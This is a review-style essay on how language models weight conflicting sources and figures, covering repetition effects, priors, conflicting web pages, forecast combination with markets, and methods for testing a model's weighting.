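In the version published in July 2026, Schuster and colleagues report reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The figures in an earlier preprint were 99.8% and 88.8%. In the preprint, the training data included some government and social media sources, the same types that appeared in the test. For the later version, the researchers trained the model only on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on governments and social media accounts. This harder test probably explains at least part of the drop. The lower figures are also more relevant to real use, where a model will encounter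 types of source it wasn't trained on.

An easier remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this by instructing models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which made their answers worse whenever the later reports contained new information. When the reports were independent, the models' average squared distance from the exact probability rose from almost zero to 0.044. This is a third of the squared error a perfect reader would make in predicting the true answer, which is 0.133.

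The same instruction helped Haiku 5.5 when the correlation was 0.6 or 1 and harmed it when the correlation was 0 or 0.3. It is useful when a model overcounts copies and its sources are copies. If a model already weights copies correctly, the instruction can only make it discard evidence.

### The prior as a competing source

Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, so the models could not draw on their own knowledge. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) used questions that let models draw on what they knew. They gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. A prompt could include a claim from a user, a claim from a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong.

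Researchers estimated how much each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and test, a correct claim helped more when it came from a document than from a user. The average difference was small, at about 10%. Training as an assistant seems to increase this difference. The Llama models relied more on users before this training and more on documents after it.

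For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, the odds of a correct answer were 70 times as high when the model had been right without help. A correct document multiplied the odds by 10.5 and a correct user by 7.9. Li and colleagues add these three numbers and conclude that the model relied on itself for 79% of the total. But separate pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so it makes more sense to add logarithms, as Kawada and Kellis do. On that scale, the model's own knowledge accounts for 49%, about the same as the user and the document combined.

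Most of the models accepted claims too readily. A model whose own answer was wrong adopted a correct claim 78 to 90% of the time on average, but a model whose answer was right kept it against a wrong claim only 31 to 41% of the time. The claims came without evidence of their accuracy, so a model had little basis for judging them except its confidence in its own answer.

Training on a mixture of right and wrong claims made Qwen3-8B better at telling when to keep its answer, though it also changed its answer less often overall. Before training, it gave up a correct answer 82% of the time and accepted a correction 92% of the time, a difference of 10 percentage points. After training, the rates were 33% and 65%, a difference of 32 points.

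Larger models seem to move less from their priors. Naphade measured how much web documents changed the probability of a "yes" in ten Llama and Qwen models. On the fitted curve, the change falls from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to 0.12 at 70 billion, with a lot of variation around the curve. A smaller change may be correct if larger models know more, but the study can't show that because its questions had no agreed answers.

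Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors were already plausible under the model's prior. Bayes' rule justifies this if the prior and the source are independent, but not if the model learned its answer from the same page in training.

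## Questions on which web pages disagree

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the conflicting sources themselves. Real web pages disagree for reasons nobody planned, and a model has to work out the reason before it can decide how much weight to give each figure. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) gives the example "How many exoplanets have been discovered?" Pages give different totals because astronomers keep finding planets and old articles stay online. A person would take the latest total and ignore the others.

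### Five types of search result

Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five types and give each an expected response, based on what a person would usually do. The third column below applies their scheme to numerical answers, because they don't set out rules for numbers. The last column shows how many of their 458 test questions belong to each type.

| Type | Expected response | What this means for a number | Questions |
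|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly | Give one figure and ignore differences in rounding | 161 |
| Complementary information (the answers can all be true) | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | Give a separate figure for each definition | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Describe the disagreement neutrally | Give a range, or each estimate with its source | 115 |
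| Outdated information | Prefer the latest information | Give the latest figure and its date | 62 |
| Misinformation | Disregard the inaccurate source | Leave the wrong figure out | 5 |

A weighted average is clearly appropriate only when the pages report conflicting research outcomes. When they disagree because of outdated information or misinformation, some figures should get no weight. When they give complementary information, the figures are answers to different questions.

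One test question asks how many people have been on the International Space Station. The search results gave 244 for September 2021, 258 for May 2022 and 279 for March 2024. The plain average is 260, which was probably right at some point in 2022. If the newest page is the focal source, the correct Source Preference Index on that page's date is 1. The older figures still help show the trend, which was about one new visitor a month between the last two dates. Someone asking a year after the newest page should therefore expect about 290, which is more than any of the pages gives.

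Differences in definition can be hard to see in a search engine's short extracts. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave models a longer passage from each page, along with the page's title and, where available, its publication date.

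They found only five cases of misinformation, perhaps because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. But they took their questions from collections known to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type of conflict is in ordinary searches.

### Recognising the type and responding to it

Each question came with an average of 9.2 search results. Two annotators labeled the type of conflict, and a third reviewed their decision. Given the definitions and some examples, models chose the same type as the annotators for 53% (Qwen 2.5 72B) to 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the questions. Always choosing "no conflict" would have been right for 35%.

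With a plain prompt, 59 to 68% of the models' answers matched the expected response. Another model judged the answers and was 89% accurate on 100 that people had also judged, so small differences between models mean little. Asking a model to identify the type of disagreement before answering raised the rate by 3 to 13 percentage points. Telling it the correct type raised the rate by an average of 24 points.

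The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, show where these gains came from:

| Type | Plain prompt | Model identifies the type first | Prompt gives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

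Identifying the type of conflict first helped almost only with conflicting opinions. The improvement for outdated information and misinformation was about one question. Even when the prompt included the correct type, the model responded inappropriately to a fifth of these questions. Cattan and colleagues don't report numerical questions separately, but this row is probably the closest guide to how the model handles questions like the one about exoplanets.

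For questions with a single correct answer, 87 to 92% of responses to the plain prompt included that answer, but a response counted even if it also included wrong ones. Cattan and colleagues read 40 unsuitable responses from Gemini and found that it often hedged or listed several answers when only one was current. In one response about the space station, a model gave 258 and then added that other sources gave "over 260", as if the sources disagreed about the same date.

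On disputed questions, Gemini often made the opposite mistake and presented only one side. The plain prompt's instruction to give a "concise" answer may have made this more likely.

Models' recall of a disagreement also depends on its cause. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models' recall of conflicting claims. Complete recall was most common when the conflict came from different methods of measurement (39%) or different definitions (31%). It was only 18% when the facts had changed over time or the sources directly contradicted each other. A model's prior may therefore be least helpful with outdated pages, where it is also likely to be out of date.

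### Sorting pages by their answers

To describe a disagreement, a model has to work out which pages give the same answer. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ConfRAG, a set of 1,814 questions. Each question comes with an average of 9.58 web pages, which average about 2,000 words. One question is whether people should avoid dairy when they have a cold. GPT-4o extracted an answer and reasons from each page and grouped the pages by answer, and two people checked the groups. For 57.2% of the questions, the groups' answers contradict each other.

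Yuan and colleagues gave each model five of the pages and told it how many groups to form. The model had to sort the pages, state each group's answer and list the supporting reasons. Five volunteers did the same for 150 questions. All three scores run from 0 to 1:

| | Grouping | Answers | Reasons | Share of valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 85% |
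| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 49% |
| People | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 100% |

Invalid groupings, such as those that left out a page or put one page in two groups, scored zero. Yuan and colleagues argue that invalid groupings were not the main problem. But if the zeros count towards the average, as their error analysis implies, GPT-4.1's valid groupings averaged about 0.61, and invalid groupings would account for more than half of its gap to the human score.

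The answer scores may be too low for both models and people, because a program looked for exact keywords. It would not match "1,200" with "1200", for instance. GPT-4.1's answer score was also lower when there were more different answers, at 0.48 for questions with two and 0.32 for those with four. Five pages about a changing quantity could easily give four different figures.

GPT-4.1 grouped pages better when they contradicted each other (0.51) than when they didn't (0.40), probably because clear contradictions are easier to separate. It also had the number of groups in advance, so the scores don't show whether it would have detected a disagreement unprompted.

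Yuan and colleagues also removed pages that seemed to support several conflicting answers. For a numerical question, this rule could exclude the most useful page, such as one explaining that car ownership is 40% in the city proper and 70% with the suburbs included. ConfRAG has no separate score for numerical questions.

### Two correct years and a false one

A search can return several correct answers together with a false one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset to test this combination. One example is Michael Jordan's birth year. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third, which the researchers altered, gives 1998. A correct answer includes 1963 and 1956 but not 1998.

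The 500 questions average 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each, and an average of 1.7 of those documents are false or irrelevant. A response counted as correct only if it included every correct answer and none of the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 32.6% of the questions right, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%. All three scored 20 to 27 percentage points higher on another set of ambiguous questions, which had no deliberately false or irrelevant documents.

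Wang and colleagues also varied the number of pages supporting each answer to 200 questions that had two correct answers. When one answer's support rose from one page to three and the other's stayed at one, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 8%. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to leave out the answer with less support. The number of pages is irrelevant here because the professor's birth year is correct even if more pages are about the basketball player.

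Extra false pages lowered accuracy much more. It fell by 46% when the number of pages supporting a false answer rose from one to three. This is consistent with the effect of repetition in the experiments with social media accounts.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies defended or revised their answers over up to three rounds, and another copy combined the results. This keeps a single page from being overlooked when several others agree. The method raised scores on RAMDocs, but only to 34.4% for Llama, 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.4% for Qwen. In a separate analysis with Llama, about 31% of the method's answers were still wrong.

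### Research agents and inconsistent figures

The models in these tests were given their pages, but research agents also decide what to read and when to stop. *DRNOISE*, the benchmark that adds one page with a false answer, includes two types of task whose answers are numbers or dates. Without the false page, four strong models together gave the correct date in 27 of 40 attempts and the correct total cost in 17 of 40. With it, they got 3 dates and no costs right. Across all types of task, their accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points.

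Part of the reason is that agents stop searching too early. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches without the false page and 4.5 with it. When the prompt contained all the relevant records as well as the false page, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly, so it could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence. In the normal search setting, it answered 12 correctly. A general instruction to verify the answer raised this to 28. A more specific instruction, to check any summary against the underlying records and trust the records if they differed, raised it to 67. Because that instruction closely describes the trap, this result probably overstates how much a prompt would help with ordinary searches.

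*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at how agents report uncertain figures. Each of its 100 tasks asks eight questions about each of eight companies or similar subjects. One question, for example, asks for a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle. The prompt lets an agent answer with a number, a range or "not available", and tells it not to invent precision.

One of the eight questions in each task tests how agents handle conflicting or missing evidence. On these questions, nine models scored an average of 27.7%, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 34.2%. The score covers both questions on which sources conflict and questions about figures that no reliable source has published. Where sources conflict, an answer must either fall within a reference range or point out the disagreement and cite its cause. An agent can meet this requirement without mentioning the disagreement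 if its figure happens to fall within the range.

Two people also classified 500 wrong or incomplete answers from all types of question. Two of their categories concern disclosure:

| Share of failures | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Silent source choice | 18% | 14% |
| Hallucinated precision (an exact figure where only a range or "not available" was justified) | 22% | 38% |

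These shares show that models gave unjustifiably exact figures even when the prompt offered them a range. Because they are shares of failures, they don't measure how often a model hides a disagreement. One question asked for the profit margin of a Qualcomm product line, which the company doesn't publish. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise figure from an anonymous blog, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range and explained its method, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available.

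### One figure or the whole disagreement

The due-diligence experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest test of whether models disclose numerical conflicts. Models working alone flagged at most about a third of the conflicts for which they had found both figures. Under the experiment's strict standard, a report had to point out the discrepancy, say that someone needs to reconcile it and describe the comparison accurately.

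Liu and colleagues tested whether models disclose conflicting evidence on 100 disputed yes-or-no questions. They split each response into claims and checked every claim against every retrieved document. For 51 to 54% of the claims in responses from GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, some documents supported the claim and others contradicted it. A claim that acknowledged both sides would not have counted as contradicted, so about half of the claims left out opposing evidence. Prompting for a more balanced answer changed this share by at most 2 percentage points, and the most strongly worded prompt made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

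A single figure without comment is easy to use, but the reader can't see that the model chose it over others. Suppose a model reports that 40% of a city's households own a car and doesn't mention that another page, which includes the suburbs, gives 70%. Someone planning parking for the whole metropolitan area would have no reason to suspect that 40% was the wrong figure. If the pages disagreed because of an error, the reader couldn't spot that either.

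Listing every figure also has drawbacks. A reader who sees 244, 258 and 279 visitors without dates has to repeat the research to find out which is current. A range of "244 to 279" is worse, because it presents a known increase as uncertainty about the present number. When sources disagree about the same quantity, a range is more appropriate, but it doesn't show which values are most likely. With standard errors of 2, 4 and 10 for the car figures, "between 40 and 70" would hide that the best estimate is probably in the 40s.

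*DataRecycle* (2026) describes a system that handles three kinds of disagreement differently when it collects data from the web. If three pages give "more than 3", 3.5 and 3.54, it merges them and keeps the most detailed value, without taking the extra digits as evidence of accuracy. If the pages use different definitions, the user can choose one or keep both as separate quantities. If they contradict each other about the same quantity, the system keeps the competing figures and shows readers how much support each has. It bases this support on scores for source quality, so the weights are reliable only if those scores are.

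## Combining expert forecasts and crowd estimates

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, a researcher can score each source and the combined forecast, then work out which weights would have done best. This isn't always possible when web pages disagree about a figure such as car ownership, because the true figure may never be known.

Most studies in this section use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

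### Two models and the crowd's median

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to answer 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the models could not have learned them in training. Each model first gave a range of probabilities, and the midpoint of that range served as its forecast. The researchers then showed it the human crowd's median forecast and let it revise its own. In the prompt, they told it that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked it to balance the risks of giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

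| Brier score | First forecast | After seeing the crowd's median | Plain average of the first forecast and the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but this is weak evidence that they used the right weight. If a crowd is at least as accurate as a model, moving the model's estimate any fixed share of the way towards the crowd's will improve the model's score. The plain average is a harder test, and both models did significantly worse than it.

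The scores also give a rough idea of the weights. If a model always gives the crowd a weight of w, its revised forecasts have a Brier score of

(1 − w) × model's score + w × crowd's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the mean squared gap between the model's and the crowd's forecasts. The last term is the benefit of averaging, which is larger when the two forecasts differ more. For any crowd score from 0.10 to 0.14, the figures in the table imply a weight of 0.30 to 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.40 to 0.42 for Claude 2. Both are below the equal share of 0.5, much as Yaniv's students gave too little weight to advice. If the crowd's score was above 0.14, however, a weight well above 0.5 would fit GPT-4's results too. The published scores are also rounded, which makes these weights approximate.

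A model could also lose accuracy by copying the crowd on some questions and ignoring it on others, as some models may have done with text and images. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the size of a revision was closely related to the initial gap (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). Those correlations don't show that the revisions were the right size, though, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way toward the crowd's estimate would have a correlation of 1.

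The evidence is weaker than the significance tests make it appear. The researchers ran each question three times and treated each model's 93 forecasts as independent, although there were only 31 outcomes.

### Forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey

A plain average isn't always the most accurate way to combine forecasts. Ren and Wang gave the model Qwen individual experts' forecasts of euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment from a quarterly European Central Bank survey, along with the experts' forecasts and the true values for the previous three quarters. They instructed Qwen to weight experts by their past accuracy, correct for their tendency to react late, and account for the recent trend in the true values.

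The next table compares the models' typical errors with those of the experts' plain average. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All three indicators, one year ahead | −11%* | −8% |
| Growth, one year ahead | −23%* | −23%* |
| Inflation, one year ahead | −3% | −3% |
| Unemployment, one year ahead | −6%* | +6% |
| All three indicators, two years ahead | −6% | +13% |

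Most of the gain came from forecasts of growth, and that gain depends on how Ren and Wang measured the errors. When they used absolute instead of percentage errors, Qwen's gain on growth fell to 12% and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The choice should not affect the comparison, because percentage errors divide both methods' errors by the same true value, and it made no difference for inflation or unemployment. It may have mattered for growth because a percentage error has no usable logarithm when growth is negative, so the percentage-error analysis may have left out the recessions.

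The comparison also gave Qwen an important advantage over the plain average, which uses no recent outcomes. In one example that Ren and Wang print, Qwen combines forecasts for the last quarter of 1999 after comparing the experts' third-quarter forecasts with the actual figure of 3.1. If these dates refer to the quarters being forecast, as they seem to, experts forecasting a year ahead could not have known that figure. A simple rule that repeated the latest true value, or shifted the experts' average by its latest error, would have had the same advantage. Without a comparison to such a rule, the 11% gain can't show that Qwen weighted the experts well.

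Qwen may also have memorized the outcomes during training. The survey data go back to 1999, the prompt named the bank and the date, and growth and inflation figures for most of that period were widely available online before Qwen's training. Testing only on quarters after the training ended would rule this out. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) takes a related precaution when it compares models with a prediction market. In addition to the market's final price, it uses the last price before each model's training data ended, so that the crowd has no later information than the model.

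Removing any one of the three instructions cut Qwen's gain to 3 or 4%, which was not significant. Ren and Wang conclude that all three are essential. But if each instruction had a separate benefit, removing one should not have eliminated about two thirds or more of the gain each time. The instructions may work only in combination, or the result may be sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Another experiment supports the second possibility. Telling the model that it had a positive outlook on the future lowered its unemployment forecasts and raised its growth forecasts at turning points, although this sentence contained no information about the economy.

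In the main analysis, Qwen's one-year advantage was about 20% when the experts disagreed more than usual and 4% otherwise. Better weighting could explain this difference, since weights hardly matter when the forecasts are nearly equal. Relying on recent outcomes could also explain it, because experts disagree most when conditions are changing and old forecasts are out of date.

### How much weight a model's forecast deserves beside a market price

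In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price serves as a crowd forecast. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared such prices with the forecasts of four recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. From 14 September 2026, the researchers saved web search results for 150 open questions every two days. The models later read the saved results in order, with the market prices removed, and made a new forecast after each set, so they had only information that was available before the outcome.

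The table gives Brier scores for the 144 questions that had been settled.

| Forecast | Last forecast before the event | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market alone | 0.176 | 0.199 |

The blends improve as the market's weight rises, and the market alone is best. By the formula above, a less accurate source deserves some weight only if D exceeds the difference between the two Brier scores. For the last forecasts, the half-and-half blend implies a D of about 0.034 and the difference in scores is 0.043, so the best weight for the models is zero. Across all forecasts, the best weight for the models is about 0.02.

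Giving some weight to a model can improve a forecast even when the model is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs several copies of a model with web search and combines their forecasts. On 1,610 questions drawn from 322 markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. The weights that would have minimised the error were 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the market, and this combination scored 0.106, better than either alone. Here D was about 0.044, almost three times the difference in scores, so the system's errors differed enough from the market's to make the combination more accurate.

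On another 76 market questions, the fitted weights were 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the market (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). But when Alur and colleagues tested the combination on questions left out of the fit, it scored 0.079, worse than the system alone at 0.075. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00, so too little data again made the fitted weights unreliable, as in the forecast combination puzzle. The system's score also matches that of a version that had seen the market price. If it was the same version, its forecasts already took the price into account, and a small extra weight for the market would be expected.

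Fitted weights can also be wrong if the model sees information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues used questions about past events and tried to limit searches to earlier pages. They estimate that 1.65% of search results still revealed later information, and that this barely affected the scores. Tao and colleagues found a much bigger problem when they repeated their searches after the events with date filters switched on. On a sample of 60 questions, Gemini scored 0.137 with results from one search service and 0.080 with results from another, both better (lower) than the market's 0.176 on the full set. Weights fitted to such forecasts would favor the model over the market only because the model had seen the answers. In a live test that ruled this out, the AIA system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but with only 64 questions the difference could be chance.

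A single weight for all questions may also be too crude. In the study by Tao and colleagues, the models' scores were within 0.004 of the market's on standard sports bets, so the market's large advantage came from other questions. One was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or less, but the market put the probability at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders probably had sales data that the searches missed. On a question about review scores, by contrast, the models found the deciding scores online and raised their forecasts while the market was still below 50%.

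### Models that see the price

A model that sees the market price has to set the weight itself. Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market's quotes and let it make small simulated trades. Its forecasts moved about halfway to the market price, which amounts to giving the price a weight of about 0.5. This improved Gemini's Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. The calculated half-and-half blend in the table was only 0.006 worse than the market, although it used the mean of four models instead of Gemini alone. The trading task may have encouraged Gemini to keep some of its disagreement, since a trader who always agrees with the market has no reason to trade.

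The AIA experiments show a similar pattern on market questions when the model could not search the web. Its Brier score was 0.116 without the market price and 0.103 with it. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. If the model used a constant weight, the formula implies that it gave the price a weight of at most 0.65. When the system could search, seeing the price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075, and both scores were better than that of the price alone.

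*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares forecasting agents that all had the crowd's forecast in their prompts. On 200 market questions, Murphy's own agent had a Brier score of about 0.026, compared with 0.034 for the crowd's forecast alone, but the difference was not significant. Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, each tested on half of the questions, did slightly worse than the crowd, but those differences could also be due to chance. These agents may have added information to the crowd's forecast, but 200 questions are too few to tell.

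### Asking a model to merge ten forecasts

Alur and colleagues directly compared calculated combinations with ones that a model made. They ran their forecasting agent ten times on each of 498 questions and merged the ten forecasts in several ways:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| A model reads the ten forecasts and gives its own | 0.1168 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
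| One of the ten at random | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| A model looks for disagreements and runs new searches | 0.1125 |

(The two figures for a random forecast come from two separate comparisons.)

The model that read the ten forecasts and gave its own did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it gave outliers too much weight. If one forecast is 95% and the other nine are near 60%, the outlier may come with the most striking argument. But all ten forecasts came from the same agent, and its track record gave no reason to trust one run more than another, so equal weights are correct. Picking the best of the ten did even worse because it gives up the benefit of averaging.

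Only the version with new searches did better than the mean. It used the model's revised forecast only when the model had high confidence in the change and otherwise kept the plain mean, so it was also mostly a calculated combination. It beat the mean by 0.0015, which is less than the difference between the two random selections, so the advantage may not be real. Murphy tried a version of this method on other questions and found that it did worse than the mean, but did not report the figures.

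Making the average forecasts more extreme helped far more than any choice of weights. They were too close to 50%, so Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This improved the mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

A weighted average can't make this correction, because it can't be more extreme than all of its inputs. But a more extreme probability is sometimes right. If two forecasters start from 50%, see independent evidence and both reach 70%, someone with all of their evidence should estimate 84%. Ten runs of one agent share much of their evidence, though, so the correction probably worked mainly because the model was too cautious.

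### Disks in a jar

In the experiment closest to the car question, models estimated a number instead of a probability. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, showed 14 photographs of a jar containing between 38 and 589 plastic disks to three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first estimated the number of disks on its own. The researchers then put them in groups of three, one of each model, and let them discuss the photograph in very short messages until they agreed on a number.

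The researchers measured squared errors on a log scale, which are converted here into typical factors. The models' first estimates were off by a factor of about 3.0, the plain average of a group's three estimates by about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on after discussion by about 2.5. Discussion therefore reduced the error more than averaging did, though all three errors are large.

In another condition, each model saw the other two models' estimates but could not discuss them. The revised answers were more accurate than the first ones, but less accurate than the answers the models agreed on in discussion. This condition required the models to weight conflicting figures, but it doesn't isolate the weights they used. If all three models moved the same fraction of the way towards the others' estimates on a log scale, the group's average would not change. An improvement in that average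 must come from the less accurate models moving further, or from a second look at the photograph, which they saw again each time.

Discussion helped only when the groups contained different models. Groups of three copies of the same model did no better than the average of that model's independent estimates, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

Unequal weights could have done better than averaging or discussion. Gemini's estimates were more accurate than the numbers the mixed groups agreed on, so the best combination would have given them most of the weight. But nobody could have known this in advance. Claude was the best of the three at predicting which research papers a conference would accept, a task on which Gemini was less accurate than the groups. Past accuracy is useful for setting weights only if it was measured on a similar task.

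The researchers also had the models predict 44 results from the 2026 football World Cup without searching the web. The discussion groups' average forecast was more accurate than the average of independent forecasts for 31 of them. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the market's price, and Gemini alone again did better than the groups. With only 44 results, 35 of them wins for the market's favourite, the test could detect only a large difference from the market.

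### When a calculation does worse

The models in these experiments mostly received finished estimates. Text that contains evidence but no estimate is harder to combine by formula because it must first be converted into numbers. Murphy tried this with 80 questions. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. The logarithm of the ratio between the two ratings measured the strength of the evidence in that batch, and a formula added the logarithms to the initial log-odds.

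The best version of this formula had a Brier score of 0.117, worse than the 0.088 the agent achieved when it read the same evidence and updated its probability itself. The formula worked best when Murphy reduced every piece of evidence to 35% of its calculated strength, as one would expect if search results overlap and the formula counts the same facts more than once. Murphy chose that percentage using the same 80 questions, which favoured the formula.

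Bayes' rule gives the right answer when its inputs are right, but the ratings were poor inputs. A weighted average of survey figures also depends on its inputs, but these are already numbers, and the sources sometimes state their standard errors. For the car question, a model could find the three documents, check whether they cover the same area and date, and pass the figures and standard errors to a short program. The program would not give an outlier extra weight because it came with a striking argument, but it could not detect that the figure of 70 included the suburbs, so the model would have to check that first.

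## How to test a model's weighting

A test of how a model weights several figures with stated standard errors could borrow most of its parts from the experiments already described.

### Documents with known errors

The researcher starts from the true value and builds the documents around it:

1. Invent a town and choose its true percentage of car-owning households.
2. Draw an error for each source from a bell curve with a chosen standard deviation, such as 2, 4 or 10 points, and add it to the true value.
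3. If the errors should be correlated, build each one as s × (√ρ × shared + √(1 − ρ) × own), where s is the source's standard deviation. "Shared" is one random number that all the sources use, "own" is a separate one for each source, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Every pair of sources then has a correlation of ρ.
4. Write a short document around each figure, with its place, date, definition and stated standard error.
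5. Ask for a single number, in a new conversation each time.

Because the researcher chose the errors, the correct weights follow from them by calculation, and each answer can be compared with the truth.

Kawada and Kellis point out that tests that replace a tool's correct result with an arbitrary wrong one can miss an important case, because models adopt an error more readily when it is plausible under their prior. When the question is about a real quantity, the researcher should therefore give some documents errors that put their figures close to the model's prior. The researcher should also rotate publishers' names among the documents to separate a name's effect from that of the stated error.

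Randomly generated documents are good for measuring a model's accuracy but poor for measuring its weights, because the figures in each document all lie near the same true value. If true values vary between towns with a standard deviation of 15 points, the figures from sources with errors of 2 and 4 points have a correlation of 0.96. A researcher can then hardly determine by regression which of the two the model followed. The researcher needs a second set of prompts in which each figure varies independently, as in the experiment by Pradhan and Goley, where each source had a high and a low value.

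### Moving one figure

Suppose that a model reads the figures 40, 46 and 70, with standard errors of 2, 4 and 10, and its answers average 51.1. When the researcher changes only the 70 to 80, they average 54.1. The third document's weight is

(54.1 − 51.1) / (80 − 70) = 0.30,

when inverse-variance weighting would give it 0.03. If the other two documents share the rest equally, they have weights of 0.35 each, and the variance of the estimate's error is

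0.35² × 2² + 0.35² × 4² + 0.30² × 10² = 11.5,

compared with 3.1 for the correct weights. The standard error is 3.4 points instead of 1.8, so the model would have done better to repeat the first document's 40.

The equal split is an assumption, because a model that gave all three documents a weight of 0.30 and the remaining 0.10 to a prior of 43 would produce the same two answers. The Source Preference Index is 0.30 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Changing the 40 to 50 would distinguish them, because the estimate would rise by 3.5 points in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

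A model that takes the standard errors into account can also produce a large shift. The random-effects method makes the weights more equal when the figures disagree more than their standard errors predict, and moving the 70 to 80 adds disagreement. Its estimate would rise from 47.9 to 51.4, an apparent weight of 0.35, although the method gives that document a weight of only 0.19 before the move and 0.23 after it. The researcher should therefore repeat the measurement with figures that agree about as well as their standard errors predict. If the third figure then moves from 38 to 43, the random-effects method and inverse-variance weighting both raise the estimate by less than 0.2 points, while a model with a fixed weight of 0.30 would raise it by 1.5.

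Perception researchers have long used small shifts of this kind to find out how people combine sight with touch. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, describes two weaknesses of the method. One is that a small bias can hide the weight a reader gives to a source. Suppose two sources with standard errors of 4 and 10 both indicate 40, and the experimenter raises the second to 50. A reader who weights them correctly answers 41.4. A reader who uses the same weights but reads the first figure as 1.6 points too low answers 40.0, so the second source seems to have no influence. Subtracting the answer to the unshifted version removes the bias if it is the same in both versions.

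The other weakness is that an average doesn't show whether a model combines its sources or switches between them. A model that answered 70 on 30% of runs and 43 on the rest would also average 51.1, and 54.1 after the move. The distribution of answers does show the difference, because the switching model's answers would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Across randomly generated documents, its mean squared error would be 33.5, almost three times that of a model that gave the weighted average every time.

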